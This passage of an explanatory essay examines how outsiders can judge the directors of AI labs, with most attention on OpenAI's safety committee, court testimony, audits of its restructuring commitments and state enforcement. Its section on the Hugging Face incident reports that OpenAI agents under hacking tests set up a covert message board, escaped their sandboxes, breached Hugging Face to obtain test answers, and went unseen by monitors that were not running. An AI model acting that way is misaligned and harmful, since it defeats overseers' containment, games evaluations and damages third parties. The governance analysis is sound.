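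Christiano committed to very little in the statement. He agreed to serve on the committee and hoped to provide expertise. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He listed steps that developers could take, including slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risk, but did not promise to vote for any of them. He also did not name a test result that would make him vote to halt a release, promise to make his disagreements public, or state any condition under which he would resign.

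Christiano wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and all other AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This standard is sensible, and it applies to Christiano himself, so people who trust him should not trust OpenAI more just because he is there. But outsiders can verify very little of what his committee does. If OpenAI releases a model three months late, they can't tell whether Christiano insisted on the delay or the engineers were behind schedule. To apply his standard, outsiders need disclosures that he has not promised and may not be able to make alone.

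Christiano's earlier record on candour is mixed. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former employees who had gone on to influential jobs, including Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and encouraged any who were free of such agreements to say so. He answered fully when readers asked him about it after his appointment to the board, but by then people had wondered for two years. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly, and added that he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still held none.

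Some AI safety researchers thought Christiano should have refused the seat because a director can't speak plainly about the company, and one gave up membership of a shared research centre in protest. Others replied that it is useful for some thoughtful people to work inside powerful institutions, even if they lose their public voice. I find the reply persuasive as a defence of his choice, but outsiders will now get less evidence about him than they did before he joined.

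### Testimony under oath

Sworn testimony is better evidence than a press release, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can question the witness. Several of OpenAI's current and former leaders testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, and much of the questioning was about Altman's honesty.

Toner testified that the board fired Altman over a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then a director, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. She said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury,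 OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026).

Altman disputed the portrayal of him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026).

The witnesses against Altman had their own interests. Murati now runs a competing company, and Toner lost her board seat when he came back. Their accounts agree but are not independent, since the people who wanted to fire Altman had discussed his behaviour with each other. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. Murati's account of the safety review is the most useful part for an outsider because it is specific enough to check. Somebody could ask the lawyers whether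 they cleared the model, but could not check a "pattern of behavior" in that way.

Testimony also comes late, and only if somebody sues. Mint reported that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board was extremely concerned about the release of ChatGPT without proper communication with it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the public waited three and a half years to hear her account.

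### Reasons for leaving

People who leave a board tend to give a polite reason, which may be true but incomplete. When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, he cited a conflict with his work at Tesla, which was also developing AI (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). At the trial, OpenAI's side described a struggle over who would control the organisation, and its lawyers produced messages that appeared to show Musk trying to poach its staff before he left (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The conflict with Tesla was real, but anyone who relied on Musk's explanation in 2018 would not have known about the struggle for control.

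A fuller explanation can take months. Toner left the board in November 2023 and gave her first extensive public account in May 2024, as Hetzner (2024) reported.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2026, and by August he was the company's first head of global affairs (Business Today, *Anthropic appoints Mariano Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief*). There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but outsiders can't rule it out. A rule that trustees must wait a year before working for Anthropic would have spared him the suspicion.

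Larry Summers's departure from OpenAI's board is the clearest case of outside disclosure ending a directorship at an AI lab. Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board in November 2023, just after Altman's return, and conducted an internal review of Altman's firing. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises appointments to powerful posts, said at the time that choosing him showed OpenAI was "unserious about the interests of humanity". Despite this criticism, Summers stayed on the board for two years.

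In November 2025, a committee of the US House of Representatives released emails between Larry Summers, then an OpenAI director, and Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender who died in 2019. The following Monday, Summers said that he was "deeply ashamed" and would step back from public commitments. It was not clear at first whether this included OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI's board after release of emails*. He resigned from the board two days after his statement. No survivor has accused Summers of wrongdoing, and no public record suggests that he took part in Epstein's crimes, according to Hutchinson (2025), in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*.

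Summers's resignation had no apparent connection with OpenAI's mission. He explained it as part of his withdrawal from public life, the board thanked him, and neither mentioned any decision about AI. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reports that he gave up or lost other positions in the same week, including his work for Bloomberg TV and The New York Times.

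Still, the case shows how quickly a director can leave a board when outsiders have the right evidence. A congressional committee had published Summers's own words, and readers needed no expertise to judge them. If a director voted to skip a safety test, the public would probably not see the minutes, and most readers would not know whether the test mattered.

### Making character easier to see

Outsiders could learn more if directors agreed to the four practices below. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted any of them as a general rule for its directors.

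**Public questioning before appointment.** Bernanke and Nakasone both answered senators' questions in public before they took their government posts. A lab could ask its candidates to spend two hours with independent questioners. The questions should be about particular events and decisions, such as when the candidate last voted against a chief executive and what happened afterwards, or what the candidate would need to know before releasing a model that sometimes hides its mistakes. Candidates would rehearse, and some would decline to answer hypothetical questions. But a definite answer commits the director, and a refusal to describe any past disagreement is also informative.

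**Stated conditions for dissent or resignation.** One Anthropic employee has published part of a personal list of reasons to quit, including the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement and a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy. The employee also promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. A reader then asked whether Anthropic's later rewriting of that policy counted as a violation, and if not, what would. Such ambiguity is the main problem with these lists, because a condition is useful only if a stranger can tell whether it has happened. An example of a clear condition is "the company releases a model that the safety committee voted to halt".

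Delaware law lets a director submit a resignation that takes effect when a stated event occurs, so a director could make a promise to resign automatic. That could backfire, because managers who wanted to remove a stubborn director would know which event to bring about. For most breaches, I would rather see directors promise to dissent publicly and stay. Either promise binds only the director who makes it, so binding later directors requires other tools.

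Many people who work in governance think that a director who disagrees with the board should argue in private, and resign before going public. This convention protects frank discussion, and directors also have a legal duty to keep the company's secrets. But it means outsiders usually hear from dissenters only after they have lost their power. A board could publish the vote on each major safety decision, with the names of those who lost and a paragraph from each, leaving out technical details that would help attackers or competitors. The Fed does something similar with decisions that move markets. Some of the real argument would probably shift to private phone calls, so the practice should cover only a few important decisions.

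Directors who try to satisfy the whole public learn to say nothing that anyone could misunderstand, and their statements become useless. A few well-informed people who watch closely can follow a complicated reason for an unpopular vote. A board could let three outsiders read its minutes and interview directors and staff in confidence. The danger is that the three become friends with the people they are judging, so they should work as openly as they can and publish who chose them, what they asked for, what the company refused, and whether each director kept their promises.

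### When circumstances are stronger than character

Sutskever's case is a reason not to expect too much from judging a director's character. He told the board in a memo that Altman lied, and he helped fire Altman. Within days he signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and he later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He may still have thought Altman was just as dishonest, but by then most of the staff were threatening to leave.

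Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of committed directors would hold out in a crisis like that one, compared with a tenth of uncommitted ones. A director with a 50% chance of being committed then has a 30% chance of holding out. If careful vetting finds someone with a 91% chance of being committed, the chance of holding out rises to 46%, which is a big improvement but still less than half. If better conditions also raised the share of committed directors who hold out from 50% to 80%, the same person would have a 74% chance of holding out.

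Some of those conditions are within a board's control. In 2023 OpenAI's directors told the public only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. Employees had to decide whether to believe an accusation they could not assess against a chief executive they knew. If the board had been ready to show the staff its evidence, each director would have needed less courage.

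## Checking what the board does against what it promised

Outsiders can judge a board in office by comparing what it does with what the company promised. The usual trouble is that the standard moves. A supporter can nearly always find a sense in which the company kept a vague promise, and a critic can find a sense in which it did not. It helps to turn each promise into a test before looking for the answer:

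1. Copy the promise word for word, with its date and the body that made it.
2. Write down what would count as breaking it, and by when.
3. Name the piece of evidence that would settle the question, and who holds it.
4. Record the promise as kept, broken or impossible to see, and look again when the date has passed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, shows why the exact words of a promise matter. OpenAI promised to review the framework, and potentially update it, "at least once a year". It last changed the document in April 2025, and Not For Private Gain called it outdated in September 2026. But OpenAI could keep its promise with a review that changed nothing, and nobody outside would hear about it, so the right entry for this promise is "impossible to see".

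The same framework makes a second promise that outsiders can check. OpenAI wrote that it would update the document further before any model reached a "critical" capability level, because it had not yet worked out the safeguards for such a model. By early September 2026, it had designated Astra, a forthcoming model, as having critical hacking capabilities, but had not made the update. OpenAI therefore broke its promise, unless it regards the statement as an intention rather than a commitment.

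### What the safety committee can do

OpenAI's most important promises concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum set out its powers. The committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions in this area. Its chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend all of that board's meetings. The committee can also require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

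These are strong powers for a committee of part-time directors, but three things about them are unclear.

First, outsiders cannot tell exactly how far the committee's powers extend. Its authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution and its approval right from the contract, and OpenAI has published neither document. The memorandum adds only that the approval right should be "consistent with current practice", which outsiders have not seen.

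The chair's right to information is also limited. Under paragraph 10, he receives whatever OpenAI Group's board receives, plus anything else on safety that reaches that board. It does not entitle him to hear about a problem that managers have not told the board about.

The memorandum does not specify whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The phrase "up to and including halting the release" could mean that the committee can do no more than halt a release, even though it also oversees development. But Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that the mission-only rule applies to everything the committee's members do in that role, which would include any decision about a training run.

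Most of what the public knows about the committee's use of these powers comes from a few sentences of testimony. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data before its final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said the company had not pushed back.

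The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it, because Kolter said under oath that it had caused delays. But he did not name the models, or say how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. He also spoke of requests, while paragraph 11 gives the committee power to impose requirements. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

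Later decisions have been no easier to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but also raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. The explanation came from an employee, head of safety systems Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The committee may have insisted on the delay, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards, and each possibility would reflect very differently on the directors.

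### An audit of 20 commitments

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed the restructuring agreements and gave a verdict on each of 20 commitments. The group had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, so it had no reason to be generous. It cited its evidence for each doubtful verdict, so a reader who disagrees can change that verdict.

| Verdict | Number | Commitments, with paragraphs of the California memorandum |
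|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California (1); the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group's board (2); one mission for both bodies (3); publishing the OpenAI Charter (4); the SSC's power to require safety measures (11) |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties (5); charitable assets (6); Foundation approval of major changes (7); the SSC's status and approval right (9); its chair's access to meetings (10); meetings with the attorney general (18); advance notice of major changes (19); training for directors on both boards (21) |
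| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule on safety (8); resources for the Foundation (13); majority of independent directors (15) |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others (12) |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees (16) |
| Undecided | 2 | A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board (14); annual public report (17) |

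Thirteen of the 20 are rated "presumed compliant", meaning nobody has seen a breach. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one.

Suppose an outsider starts 80% confident that OpenAI keeps a given promise. If a breach has a 90% chance of coming to light, hearing of no breach raises that confidence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%. If a breach has a 5% chance of coming to light, hearing of no breach raises it only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95), or about 81%.

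Only two of the eight presumed entries, paragraphs 7 and 19, are mostly visible to the public. They cover events such as a change of mission or control, which would probably reach the press or the public files in Delaware. The other six are largely hidden. The public would be unlikely to find out if OpenAI cancelled its meetings with the attorney general, skipped the training or kept Kolter out of a board meeting. The hidden entries also include the contract behind the committee's approval right, which may be the most important document in the arrangement.

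The five "compliant" entries also need careful reading. Four of them concern things that are easy to do and easy to see, like keeping an office in San Francisco. Another of these four concerns the Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI passes because the Charter is still on its website, which is all that paragraph 4 requires. How OpenAI would carry out the commitment is unknown. The fifth entry, on the committee's power to require safety measures, rests on Kolter's testimony. If Musk had not sued, this entry would probably have been marked "presumed", like eight others.

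Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation has any staff to help it oversee OpenAI Group, and lists this as possible noncompliance by the company. The Foundation's first full-time hires came in March 2026, and those it announced work on grants and general operations. But if the committee has no staff, one explanation is that the Foundation's directors never asked for any. Paragraph 13 obliges OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation "reasonably requires", and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for ten engineers and access to every unreleased model, and the company would have to provide them if the request was reasonable.

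Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some support to that explanation in court. Asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the for-profit company "ensures safety". His answer is weak evidence because the question was about research, not oversight, but it is still an odd description of a body whose committee can halt a release.

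### The two undecided entries

Christiano's appointment has since settled the first of these. Paragraph 14 calls for a "current" director, which might have meant someone already on the board in 2025, but even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment satisfied the paragraph.

The other is the report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission. Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish "fully public reports at least annually". There was no report in early September 2026, and none had come to light by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. On the ordinary reading, the first report is overdue. OpenAI could answer that the memorandum sets no date for the first report, and that a report on calendar year 2026 would naturally come out in 2027. A deadline in the original wording would have prevented that argument.

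A scholar of nonprofit accountability writing in Mint explained that a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms, so the report's contents are largely up to the people it is about. A flattering account of grants to hospitals would satisfy a lenient reader, but Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told WTOP News that an equally important question is "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity".

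Not For Private Gain has listed eight topics that the report should cover, including how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", when the committee has used its powers, and how it heard about safety incidents. The list is useful because the group wrote it before seeing the report. Anyone can count how many of the eight topics OpenAI addresses with a fact, such as a number, name or date.

### The Hugging Face incident

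In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company. The incident is the best available case for checking the committee's oversight, because OpenAI, the attacked company and outside researchers have all published accounts of it.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It gave AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) a set of very hard problems inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The sandboxes had no internet access, and the agents were not supposed to communicate. OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

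The trouble began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a shared service for installing software. Agents turned this service into a message board, and by May 26 one had used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the news did not reach the leaders who later had to deal with it.

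On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board, and resumed testing on July 7. Within about a day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

They then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for the answers to their test. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part in the attack. They stole credentials, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. An alert inside OpenAI led to an investigation on July 19, and the next day OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

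Every report of the committee's role in this comes from OpenAI and concerns the period after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its review would have "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls. A week later, it promised to go over the findings with the committee once the review was complete. A spokesperson repeated the claim about oversight to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's long account of the incident and its lessons, published on August 26, does not mention the committee.

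Outsiders still don't know whether the committee heard about the May escape before July, whether anyone asked it before testing resumed on July 7, or what it concluded from the review. If the leaders handling the July crash had not grasped what the message board was, the committee had probably never heard of it. That would be a failure of reporting more than of courage, and an example of the gap described in paragraph 10, since the chair's rights cover only information that has already reached the board.

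The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped here, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A committee that reviews only finished models will miss dangers that arise in training and testing. OpenAI has monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning and raises an alarm, and in March 2026 it had published a post about monitoring its internal coding agents. The committee could have asked whether these monitors were running on internal tests. They were not running on the tests in question. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

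Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a sign that OpenAI may have broken the mission-only rule, but the evidence for that is weak. The rule limits the reasons directors may act on, and employees seem to have made the known decisions, such as resuming the tests. There is no evidence that any director weighed investors' money against containing the agents, or considered the matter at all. This exposes a weakness in the rule, which does not cover safety decisions that never reach the directors.

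OpenAI has disclosed a good deal by the standards of most companies. It let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own investigation, and it admitted that early signals should have led to a faster response. But it left out the details most relevant to judging people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's technical report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Senator Josh Hawley wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Office of Rep. Casar published a letter calling the company's answers to the congressman insufficient because it had not released the logs he asked for. California's lawsuit over the incident, described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building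 AI* (2026), may reveal more.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Not For Private Gain considers those cases less serious, because they arose from test environments that an outside supplier had misconfigured, and the agents did not coordinate on anything like the same scale. The directors of all three companies face the same questions about when they heard and what they did. But the restructuring agreements bind only OpenAI, so there is no equivalent list of commitments to audit the other two against. For Anthropic, an outsider would have to build one from its certificate, prospectus and published safety policy.

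OpenAI responded to the incident by promising a new rule for the most severe alerts. Staff should now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is specific, but nobody outside the company can currently check whether staff follow it. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published a quarterly count of severe alerts and of how many led to a pause within the time limit.

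### Safety frameworks under California law

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives outsiders a written standard backed by legal penalties, which few voluntary promises carry.

Penalizing companies for breaking their published commitments also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework in force. Not For Private Gain compared the two. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model further if it reaches critical capability in certain fields, and to work with outside testers. The newer one omits the stopping rule and says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain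 input" from outsiders. It also deals mostly with models that OpenAI has released to customers, so little of it would have applied to the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders should read the Preparedness Framework to learn what OpenAI has promised, and the newer framework to learn which commitments could cost it money if broken.

Even a published commitment can be too vague to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high hacking risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The dispute might have been settled quickly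 if the framework had made clear whether one condition or both triggered the safeguards. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Outsiders can learn from these frameworks how a company's staff should assess a model, but not what the directors did. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself asked California's governor to strengthen the law with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

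### Assessors and auditors inside the company

Outsiders with access to a company's internal information can see far more than those who rely on public documents, but the company usually decides what they may look at and say. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR, which tests advanced models, to review how it had measured the dangers of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone could download. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. It disclosed that the review's scope was deliberately narrow, that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI had to approve its public post. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff and is not a board committee.

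OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it began a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on site as embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they examine the models' alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring systems. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

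The listed subjects do not include directors' conduct. Adding it would be a small change, because assessors who can talk to staff could ask when the committee last heard about a failed safeguard and how it responded. The answer would be more useful if the committee and the public received it at the same time, because managers could not then tone it down first.

The independent audits that OpenAI asked California's governor for could also reveal something about the board, though how much would depend largely on whether the auditors reported to directors, managers or the government. Financial auditors of listed companies report directly to a committee of independent directors, without going through the managers whose books they examine.

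### How scorecards treat the board

Scorecards turn scattered facts into grades, which helps journalists and busy investors. Readers should check where the facts came from before relying on a grade.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sends companies a survey. OpenAI answered that its goal was to respond to incidents "in a rapid, coordinated way". A year later, a warning from one of its teams took more than a month to reach the right people. The answer described a goal, so the delay didn't make it false, but readers could have learned little from it about how OpenAI would perform. Other answers are easier to check. For example, OpenAI listed METR and Apollo Research among its outside testers, and a sceptic could ask them whether they had done the testing.

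The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), uses a better method on a narrower subject. It gives the company's own words and a score for each question. OpenAI got zero on how it acquires data because it made only a general statement that it trains on public data, data from partners and data from users. Readers can see the reason for the score and disagree with it. Questions about training data reveal nothing about directors, but the same layout would work well for a board, with the promise, the evidence and the grade side by side.

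The *OpenAI Report Card* grades the board directly. On nonprofit control, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", mainly because most directors sit on both boards. This is a fair opinion but hard to use as a test, since people disagree about what the attorneys general intended.

The *Report Card*'s verdict on safety is weaker. It begins by claiming that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, while Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as compliant on keeping its mission unchanged. They differ because they rely on different documents. The word "safely" disappeared from the mission description on OpenAI's tax form for 2024, but the memorandum protects the mission in the Foundation's certificate, which has not changed since the restructuring. The *Report Card* also counts the Preparedness team among the safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. The Financial Times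 had reported this, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Someone who saw only the grade would not know that either point was contested.

The point-by-point audit is the most useful of these sources for judging directors, mainly because readers can examine each point separately. But it relies on public documents, so it cannot cover what the company has not published.

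### What OpenAI could publish

OpenAI could fill in most of the blank entries without revealing the board's private discussions. Not For Private Gain wants the company to publish the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority, the wording of the committee's approval right, and when and under what circumstances the committee delayed or halted a model. The group also asks for specific figures on the committee's staff and funding, so that people can compare one year with the next.

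A short public log would cover the committee's decisions. Each entry could give the date, the model or test concerned, what the committee asked for, and whether the company did it. The log should include requests for more information as well as formal delays, because Kolter's testimony suggests that these requests are more common and that they also slow releases. A log of formal votes alone would encourage the committee to do everything informally.

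There are serious reasons to keep some of this secret. A full account of how agents escaped a sandbox could teach others to do the same, and other users of the software they exploited may not have patched it yet. Directors may speak less freely if they expect their doubts to be published. OpenAI is also preparing to go public, after which news that the committee had delayed a major model could move the share price. The company's lawyers will be advising it to say as little as possible while a state lawsuit is under way.

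These arguments apply strongly to technical details and to the record of who argued what in a meeting. They justify delaying publication of decisions, perhaps for three months or until engineers have fixed the fault. They hardly apply to the committee's mandate or the size of its staff, since knowing how many analysts it has would not help a hacker. OpenAI also had to give the contract containing the approval right to California's attorney general, so it could publish that contract without drafting anything new.

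## Enforcement by state attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand records from OpenAI, negotiate with the company and take it to court on the public's behalf. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, have more legal power over the OpenAI Foundation's directors than any other outsider. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public, not for neglecting its mission.

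### Why an attorney general can sue a charity's directors

The law gives the public's claim against a charity to the state attorney general. A family can sue a trustee who steals from its trust, but a charity usually has no defined group of beneficiaries who could do the same. OpenAI's beneficiaries, for example, are all of humanity, and no court could hear them all.

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making charities follow their founding documents and protecting their assets, according to the office's memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The Act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so it answers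 to the attorneys general of both states.

The Act covers "public benefit corporations", but in California's nonprofit law that term means a kind of charity, not a for-profit PBC such as Anthropic.

Charity directors also have less protection in court than company directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general by Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, quotes the case and argues that a transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose is not binding, even if directors with no conflict of interest approved it.

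An attorney general usually starts by asking for information. In California, he can order a charity in writing to produce its records without first filing a lawsuit, and the order works like a subpoena. If the records show a breach, he can ask a court to stop a transaction or make the directors follow the charity's purpose. He can also sue within ten years to recover money or property that left the charity improperly.

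Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code lets the state's attorney general ask a court to remove a director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. But the legislature wrote that section for charities incorporated in California, and OpenAI's lawyers would probably argue that only Delaware law governs who may sit on the board of a Delaware corporation.

These remedies work better for stolen money than for unsafe decisions. If the Foundation's directors sold an asset to a friend for half its value, a court could order the friend to return it. If they released a model that hides its mistakes because investors wanted the revenue, the court would have nothing to recover, and the harm might already have happened. A court could still remove the directors, but the attorney general would first have to prove why they voted as they did. The attorney general's most useful power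 over safety decisions is therefore probably the ability to demand minutes and emails.

### How outside pressure changed OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's restructuring shows how much an attorney general can get from a charity that needs them not to object. Under its December 2024 plan, OpenAI's commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in it but no longer control it, and would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

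The consumer group Public Citizen had already written to California Attorney General Bonta at least twice asking him to look into OpenAI, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. When Bonta announced the final deal in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

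On April 9, 2025, more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned California's attorney general to intervene in OpenAI's for-profit transition. They doubted that OpenAI would protect its charitable assets, and feared that other startups would copy it by starting as nonprofits and later becoming businesses. OpenAI answered that it was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025).

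The open letter followed eight days later. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, as did Hart and Zingales, the economists behind the theory of amoral drift. Hedley and colleagues argued that the plan would destroy the attorneys general's own power, a point well chosen for its readers. As long as the nonprofit ran the business, both officials could enforce its directors' duty to the public. If a PBC took over, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and mission, and most of them would want more profit.

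The letter also rejected the idea that a large enough payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. It compared such a deal to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

OpenAI's main defence was that its unusual structure made it hard to raise money and hire people, and that a lab that falls behind has little influence over how AGI turns out. The signatories replied that this is a good reason only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins, and that the best evidence for that was the nonprofit's duty to the public. They also pointed out that investors had complained about the caps on their profits, which OpenAI could remove without ending nonprofit control. OpenAI has since continued to raise huge sums with the nonprofit still in control, which supports this last point.

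On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and colleagues welcomed the change in a second letter that month, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), but doubted that it was enough. They argued that a PBC's directors must weigh profit no matter who elects them. If the nonprofit fired a director for favouring investors, the replacement would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. They also argued that the attorneys general could supervise the company only as far as the nonprofit could, so a weak nonprofit would weaken state oversight too.

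Bonta and Jennings also used the review to raise safety concerns. In September 2025 they met OpenAI and then wrote to its board about reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides. They reminded the board that the restructuring was "subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. The memorandum that Bonta's office signed the next month includes a commitment to reduce risks to teenagers.

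The table compares what the April letter asked for with what the campaigners got.

| Demand in April 2025 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | Met. It appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them |
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | Met only for safety and security |
| Attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest can enforce the duty | Partly met. California can go to court over the memorandum, which gives no such right to anyone else |
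| Investors' profits stay capped | Refused. OpenAI moved to ordinary shares |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not in the memorandum |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Partly met. OpenAI must publish the Charter that contains the promise |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the company | Partly met. OpenAI Group's board decides which of its members are independent |
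| The board gets its own staff and budget | Partly met. The Foundation can claim reasonable resources from the company |
| Directors who undermined the board's decision lose their seats | Not in the memorandum |

The campaigners got the most of what they wanted on control and the least on money. Musk's lawsuit was under way at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the letters. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round, could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of 2025. Bonta and Jennings could therefore put a lot of pressure on the company just by delaying their decision. They gave up most of that leverage when they agreed not to object.

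### What California can enforce now

The memorandum gives Bonta's office regular information and advance notice of some big changes. Paragraph 18 requires senior managers of OpenAI Group to be available for scheduled meetings every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations and its progress on the mission. The paragraph does not require anyone from the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, to attend the meetings.

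Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

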